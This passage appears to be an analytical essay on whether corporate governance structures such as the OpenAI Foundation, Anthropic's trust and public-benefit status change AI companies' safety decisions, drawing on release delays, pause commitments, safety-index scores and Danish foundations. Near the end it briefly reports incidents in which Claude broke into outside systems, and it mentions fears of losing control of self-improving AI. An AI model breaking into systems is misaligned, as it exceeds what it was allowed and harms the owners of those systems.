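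In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing in 2026. He told Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, that OpenAI first had a lot to do on safety, alignment and cooperation with governments, and called this an "ill-advised moment" to list. His remarks suggest that he expects a listing to get in the way of safety work. But OpenAI could wait fairly easily. Friar had pointed out that the $122 billion it raised in March gave it flexibility, according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026).

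AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains that a company must publish its prospectus and all its confidential drafts at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors, so the public should see the terms before investors can buy. Until OpenAI publishes these documents, the October 2025 agreements are the best guide to what would happen to the OpenAI Foundation's rights.

| The Foundation's right | What it depends on | Likely effect of a listing |
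| --- | --- | --- |
| Appointing and removing OpenAI's directors | Class N shares | Survives in full |
| Approving a sale of the company or a change to its mission | Class N shares | Survives in full |
| Requiring precautions or halting a release through its safety committee | A contract with the company | Survives, unless the parties change the contract |
| Helping to block other shareholders from removing a director | Ordinary shares | Becomes weaker |
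| Sharing in OpenAI's profits and growth | Ordinary shares and a warrant | The percentage from its ordinary shares falls, though their value may rise |

Dilution would weaken the Foundation's control only to a limited extent. If the Foundation now has an estimated 23% of OpenAI's ordinary stock, issuing 10% more shares would reduce its holding to about 21%. To remove a director against its wishes, other shareholders would then need about 84% of the shares that the Foundation doesn't own, down from 87%, and the Foundation would still choose the replacement.

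As far as the published terms show, none of the Foundation's rights expires when OpenAI lists. OpenAI would need the Foundation's consent to take away the Foundation's power over directors, and would have to notify California first. But this protection is weak because most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Bankers preparing the offering might argue that investors will pay more if the safety committee has to consult the company before it halts a release. Most of the directors deciding whether the Foundation should agree would also have wanted the listing to succeed.

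A listing could also let outsiders see more of these rights. The contract that lets the committee halt a release is not public, but OpenAI would probably have to file it with its other important contracts if it listed. Investors would want to read it too, because the committee could cut off expected revenue by halting the release of OpenAI's next model.

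## Do these structures change what companies decide?

A trust, a foundation or a public-benefit charter makes a company safer only if somebody uses it, or if executives behave differently because somebody might. The best evidence would be a costly decision that the company would not have made under ordinary ownership. OpenAI's safety committee may have caused one or two. The other evidence from AI companies is weaker, and the clearest case of a body set up to protect a company's mission defying the company's owner comes from Ben & Jerry's.

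### What would count as evidence

Suppose a company postpones a dangerous model for six weeks and loses $2 billion. That alone does not show that its mission body made a difference, because the executives may have wanted the delay anyway. Better evidence would be that they had planned to release the model, the mission body objected, and they gave way. Even this test would miss cases where executives never propose a release because they expect the mission body to object, since outsiders would see no dispute.

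A single cautious decision is weak evidence that ownership affects what a company decides. For example, someone might think it equally likely that Anthropic's trust matters and that it doesn't. They expect Anthropic to hold back a dangerous model 90% of the time if the trust matters, and still 80% of the time if it doesn't, because the founders are cautious. Seeing Anthropic hold back one model should raise their confidence that the trust matters from 50% to only 53%.

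Statistical comparisons between companies also reveal little. Suppose ordinary AI companies delayed 20% of risky releases and companies with mission bodies delayed 40%. A researcher would need roughly 80 independent decisions from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. Only two frontier AI companies have mission bodies, and decisions by the same executives are not independent. The companies also differ in other ways that could affect safety. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over how to develop AI safely, and Anthropic's business customers may want predictable models more than Meta's advertisers do. With so few companies, no statistical adjustment can separate the effects of these differences from the effect of ownership.

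### Anthropic holds back Mythos

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June. Until then, it offered them only to a limited group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Dario Amodei defended this and other decisions in an October reply to a critic, Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reprints at length. Amodei wrote that releasing the model to everyone would have been "much more economically rational", and that Anthropic had probably given up much of a several-month lead.

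Mythos posed a real danger. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that it found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities and wrote working attacks without human guidance, in some cases for under $50 a run. The safety tradeoff was much like the six-week delay, but longer.

The trustees reportedly advised Anthropic to limit the release. But Amodei did not mention them when he explained the decision, and there is no public sign that the executives had wanted to release the model sooner. If the executives already intended to limit the release, the trust didn't change the outcome. OpenAI also restricted a model with strong cyber abilities that summer, after a request from the White House, so a company can reach the same decision for other reasons.

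Amodei listed other costly choices. Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons block enough legitimate research that competitors advertise their own models as more permissive. According to Davis's *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved*, Anthropic concedes in its October 2026 Public Benefit Report that verifying legitimate users can take days or weeks. Amodei also cited the dispute with the Pentagon and a refusal to sell to companies controlled from China. Mowshowitz accepts that these choices cost Anthropic a lot, but thinks that in several cases other considerations forced the company to make them. The list is decent evidence that Anthropic's leaders will sometimes accept losses for safety, but it is hardly evidence about the trust, since the same people might have made the same choices at an ordinary company they controlled.

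### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company not to train or release models above certain levels of risk without the required protections. This could have meant pausing while competitors carried on, according to Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026). In February 2026 Anthropic removed this unilateral commitment. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute describe the replacement as a promise to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do.

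Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He also argued that Anthropic can raise industry standards far more effectively if it stays at the frontier, and that a long pause would prevent it from staying there. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the research group AI Now Institute, criticized the change. She said Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself, according to the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*.

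When Anthropic introduced the policy, it required the board to consult the trust before approving any change. The trustees' advice in February is not public. They had been slow to use their power over the board. In 2024 TIME reported that the trust would gain the right to elect three of five directors that November, but its appointees seem to have first formed a majority in April 2026. If the trustees had filled the seats when they could, their appointees would probably have held a majority when the board considered the change. After gaining a majority, the trust's directors did not restore the promise during the month before one of them resigned. In July, the Future of Life Institute was still asking Anthropic to restore it.

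The trustees may have agreed with Amodei that a careful company helps nobody by pausing alone, so this doesn't prove that they failed. But the Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also weakened or abandoned promises to pause. Only two of the four companies, counting Anthropic, have mission bodies, which suggests that competition influenced these decisions more than ownership did.

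### OpenAI's safety committee

The best candidate for a decision that a mission body changed is still a pair of delays at OpenAI. The chair of the company's Safety and Security Committee testified in court that the committee, which is outside management, formally requested both. The company waited, but the public doesn't know what the delays cost or whether the executives would have waited anyway.

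The committee's power may matter more because OpenAI's leaders can override the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute criticised this arrangement. They also could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could stop a deployment without the executives' agreement, and found that Meta's safety framework gave its board no power over deployments. Of the three companies, only OpenAI is known to have an outside committee with a written right to stop executives from releasing a dangerous model.

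In September 2026, OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, 2026). Pausing training may cost more than delaying a finished product. Bourgeois said safe development starts with what "companies like ours do ourselves". It is unclear whether the committee asked for the pause, so it can't count as an intervention by the Foundation.

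### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on safety. It called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates models, and replied that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

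Neither the OpenAI Foundation nor its safety committee is known to have taken part in the decision or reviewed it afterwards. Any company may dismiss employees who leak secrets, so we can learn little about ownership from the firings alone. They matter because the committee's part-time members depend on OpenAI's staff to tell them about problems. The three researchers wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. If they are right, the committee will be less able to use its power to stop a release effectively, even though its legal rights haven't changed.

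A few months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had rated the companies' whistleblowing policies on 29 points. OpenAI scored 5.4 out of 10 overall, close to Anthropic's 5.7 and Google's 5.6. But OpenAI scored 0 on protecting employees who report AI risks to outside safety bodies and regulators, while Anthropic and Google scored 10. The Foundation could ask OpenAI to fix this without delaying any products.

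### Do companies with mission bodies score better?

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the best-known comparison of AI companies' safety practices. Its latest index, from July 2026, ranks the two companies with mission bodies highest.

| Company | Legal form | Score (maximum 4.3) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | PBC; a trust elects directors | 2.66 |
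| OpenAI | PBC; a nonprofit appoints directors | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Part of an ordinary for-profit company | 2.01 |
| Meta | Ordinary for-profit company | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | Ordinary for-profit company | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Ordinary for-profit company | 0.87 |
| xAI | Former benefit corporation; now part of SpaceX | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | Ordinary for-profit company | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Ordinary for-profit company | 0.33 |

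The average is 2.47 for the two companies with mission bodies and 0.93 for the other seven. Even Anthropic's score is only a C+.

The institute collected evidence up to June 3, 2026, on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and information sharing. It relied mainly on public documents and a survey, which five of the nine companies answered. Seven experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, choosing how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each area, then averaged the six area grades.

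If the scores were unrelated to ownership and every ranking were equally likely, the two companies with mission bodies would take the top two places one time in 36. But much of the gap comes from comparing them with companies in China and France, which work under different laws and customs. Among the five companies with American owners, the same result would happen by chance one time in ten. OpenAI's score is also closer to Google DeepMind's than to Anthropic's.

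Part of the correlation comes from the grading method. One indicator in the governance and accountability area is the company's legal structure, so a company can earn a better grade for having a mission body even if that body does nothing. Averaging the letter grades in the other five areas gives Anthropic about 2.5, OpenAI 2.1 and Google DeepMind 2.0. The order stays the same, but OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind nearly disappears.

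Disclosure also raises a company's score on the index, so a company that keeps its test results private may look negligent next to an equally careful one that publishes them. The institute acknowledges this problem and says it cannot verify what companies report about themselves.

Even a perfect measure of safety would not show whether a company's legal structure made it safer. Founders who worry about AI are more likely both to create a trust and to spend money on testing, so trusts and spending on testing would be correlated even if trusts had no effect. Comparing one company before and after a change in its legal form would be more informative. xAI gave up its benefit-corporation status in 2024 and fell from fourth place to seventh in the latest index, but the fall came long afterward, and too much else had changed by then, including xAI's owner, to attribute it to the change in legal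 form.

### Companies owned by foundations

Denmark has many more of these companies to study. Foundations control several of the country's biggest companies, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 28% of Novo Nordisk's shares but about 77% of its votes, an arrangement fairly similar to the OpenAI Foundation's minority stake and special voting shares.

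*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compares foundation-owned companies with Danish companies under other kinds of ownership. The foundation-owned companies kept the same owners for longer, replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. This supports the idea that a foundation can protect a company from short-term pressure for many years.

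Foundation ownership does not seem to ruin a business either. Foundation-owned companies are about as profitable as others, and Hansmann and Thomsen (2013), in *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, tried to explain why by studying 113 of them in Denmark from 2003 to 2008. The companies performed better where the foundation was more clearly separate from the company's management, which let the foundation's directors act like owners supervising a business. This is only a correlation, and successful companies may also find it easier to keep the two separate. The comparison is still unfavourable for OpenAI, because most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

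The Danish research measures survival, borrowing and profit, not harm to the public. A patient owner may keep a harmful product on sale for a long time. The largest shareholder of the cigar maker Scandinavian Tobacco Group, for example, belongs to a charitable foundation. The companies that founders gave to foundations may also have been unusually stable already.

A foundation that acts decisively may push a company to move faster. In October 2025 Novo Nordisk's chair and six other directors announced that they would leave after a disagreement with the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which wanted a faster and more extensive renewal of the board. The company had been losing ground to Eli Lilly in the market for obesity drugs. The foundation showed that it could replace directors who disagreed with it, which the OpenAI Foundation has not yet done since the recapitalization, but the Novo Nordisk Foundation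 was responding to a commercial problem.

### Public-benefit corporations and their investors

Research on PBCs mostly concerns who invests in them. *The Future or Fancy?* (Dorff, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon, 2021) examined early investments from 2013 to 2019 and found that ordinary venture capital firms were putting substantial money into PBCs, roughly $2.5 billion across nearly 300 companies. PBC status evidently did not deter these investors. They may have thought a public purpose was good for business, or only that it would never cost them anything, but the investment figures don't show which.

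There is some evidence that companies neglect even easy duties. *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (Murray, 2015) found that fewer than 10% of the early benefit corporations it examined had published the annual reports their states required. Delaware's rules are looser and most of these companies were small, so the finding may not apply to a company as closely watched as Anthropic. Anthropic published its Public Benefit Report shortly before listing. This may be one of the few things it has done because of its legal form, since Delaware requires PBCs to report to their shareholders, but writing a report is much easier than delaying a model.

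TIME quoted Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, calling PBC status "a flexibility, not a mandate". Studies of investment and paperwork cannot show how often directors use that flexibility. Researchers would need the minutes of board meetings where safety and profit conflicted to find out.

### Ben & Jerry's passes the test, briefly

In 2021, Ben & Jerry's independent directors decided to stop sales in the territories that Israel controls, overriding the objections of their owner, Unilever, at great cost to it. An ordinary subsidiary would have done what its parent wanted, so this case meets almost every condition for good evidence that these structures change what companies decide.

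Unilever undid the decision the following year. Fried and Reiter conclude that the directors harmed investors and achieved the opposite of their mission, according to an abstract posted by LexBlog. Later events have supported their pessimism. Ben & Jerry's sued Unilever in 2024, alleging that it had suppressed the brand's statements about Gaza. Co-founder Jerry Greenfield resigned in September 2025, saying the company had lost its independence. That December, Ben & Jerry's new parent, the Magnum Ice Cream Company, introduced term limits that forced out the chair of the independent board, Anuradha Mittal.

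A mission body may do better with a short, specific intervention than with a campaign. Unilever took about a year to undo the directors' decision, but a board's six-week delay of an AI model would be over before an owner could respond.

### Do profit incentives wear these structures down?

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call the tendency of listed companies to abandon social commitments over time "amoral drift". In their explanation, this can happen even when shareholders care about those commitments. Suppose a bidder offers $5 a share more than the market price and plans to raise profits by cutting safety work. A shareholder with 1,000 shares would gain $5,000 by selling. She dislikes the plan as much as she would dislike losing $1 million, but her shares have only a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the outcome. Refusing to sell is therefore worth an average of $1 to her,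 so she sells. If most shareholders reason this way, the bidder wins. Directors who foresee this cut the safety work themselves to keep the share price high.

The Harvard Law Review's *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) applies the idea to Anthropic and OpenAI, which were both still private. It concludes that their structures kept shareholders away from the board but left the companies exposed to employees and technology suppliers, to whom they had given large financial stakes. The article calls these groups "superstakeholders". Unlike ordinary shareholders, they can cripple a company by withdrawing their work or computing power.

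The article's main example is the November 2023 crisis at OpenAI. Employees' stock had become very valuable as the company's valuation rose from $29 billion to $80 billion in about a year. An employee paid only a salary would worry that a reckless strategy could cost them their job, but one who also holds stock has a reason to accept that risk, because success could make them rich. Microsoft, as both investor and supplier, was in a similar position. By the article's account, the nonprofit board had no duty to pursue profit but still could not resist people who wanted the company to make money.

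The article considers two ways to change these incentives, and finds problems with both:

- **Pay tied to safety.** Employees would receive more stock if the company met safety goals. But goals are hard to measure, and the company may have paid out the stock years before a danger appears. Someone outside management, such as Anthropic's trust, would have to judge the results.
- **Debt tied to the mission.** A company could sell bonds that it need not repay if it met its social goals, or cheap loans that turned into stock if it abandoned its mission. Either would make drifting expensive for shareholders. But investors willing to accept such terms are scarce, and AI companies need enormous sums.

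The best reply to the theory is that companies can resist the pressure it describes. At Anthropic, the founders' 50.1% of the general vote blocks the takeover that Hart and Zingales describe, though not the pressure from employees and suppliers. Employees may also push for caution, since people who joined a company for its mission and could easily find work elsewhere may threaten to leave over a reckless release as well as over a slow one. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer, resigned publicly in September 2026 to call for a pause in AI development. Anthropic's stock had become enormously valuable by early 2026, yet the company still held back Mythos and refused the Pentagon's terms. The Danish foundations show that control by a nonprofit can also last for decades.

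This reply refutes the claim that drift is inevitable, though the article makes that claim only tentatively. It is less reassuring about where the companies are heading. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause in the same period that it made its greatest sacrifices for safety, and both it and OpenAI have since come to depend on far more money from investors. Google DeepMind and Meta retreated too, which suggests that competition, a cause the article treats as secondary, also played a part. Even a company whose staff and suppliers cared only about safety would have to decide how to respond to its rivals.

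### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, Hart signed the "MisAnthropic Statement", organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group. According to the center's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the statement criticises Anthropic for racing to build AI that improves itself, despite the company's own warnings that people could lose control of such AI or that it could leave too much power in a few hands. The statement also accuses Anthropic of weakening its safety commitments and lobbying for regulation that serves its interests.

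At least 80 prominent people had signed the petition when The National published *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), and the organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures by November 24. The signers disagree about much else. Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, wants AI development to slow down, while Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, wants it to speed up. Some signers, including xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, have ties to other AI companies.

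The two main charges have a factual basis. Anthropic removed its promise to pause. Its prospectus describes a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps build the next, and Claude reportedly accounted for more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company*. But the statement compares Anthropic with what a safe company would do. It does not address whether Anthropic would have behaved worse without its trust, so someone could sign it and still think the trust had helped. Tegmark's signature is consistent with his own institute ranking Anthropic first in July, because the institute also graded Anthropic's preparation for the most extreme risks at D+.

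Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National's request for comment. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported that in September, after Coxon's resignation, a spokesperson claimed the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". Amodei answered similar charges more fully in his October reply to Calvin. He conceded that Anthropic had handled some things badly, including a letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude broke into outside systems, but argued that its sacrifices for safety far outweighed its mistakes. He also wrote that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size did not face harsh criticism almost every day.
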